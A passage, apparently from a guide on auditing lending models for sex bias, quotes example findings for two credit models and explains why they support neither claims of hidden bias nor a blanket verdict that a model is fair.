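> The model does not take sex as an input. Explanations differed about as much between two women as between a woman and a man, so the CEC score is not evidence that the model treats the sexes differently. This test does not rule out a disadvantage through proxies such as postcode.

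Reporting these pairs as cases of "hidden bias" would be wrong, however many of them fell in Regime B.

A third model takes sex as an input, but flipping it hardly matters:

> Changing sex moved no score by more than 0.02 points in 5,000 files and reversed no decision. The response curves for income, education and debt were also within 0.02 points of each other over the range tested. Only 12 files recorded a past default, so the audit provides little evidence about those applicants.

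The auditor should not shorten this result to "the model is fair", because the test covered only one protected attribute and the kinds of applicants in the sample, and a lender that considers sex at all may still be breaking the law.
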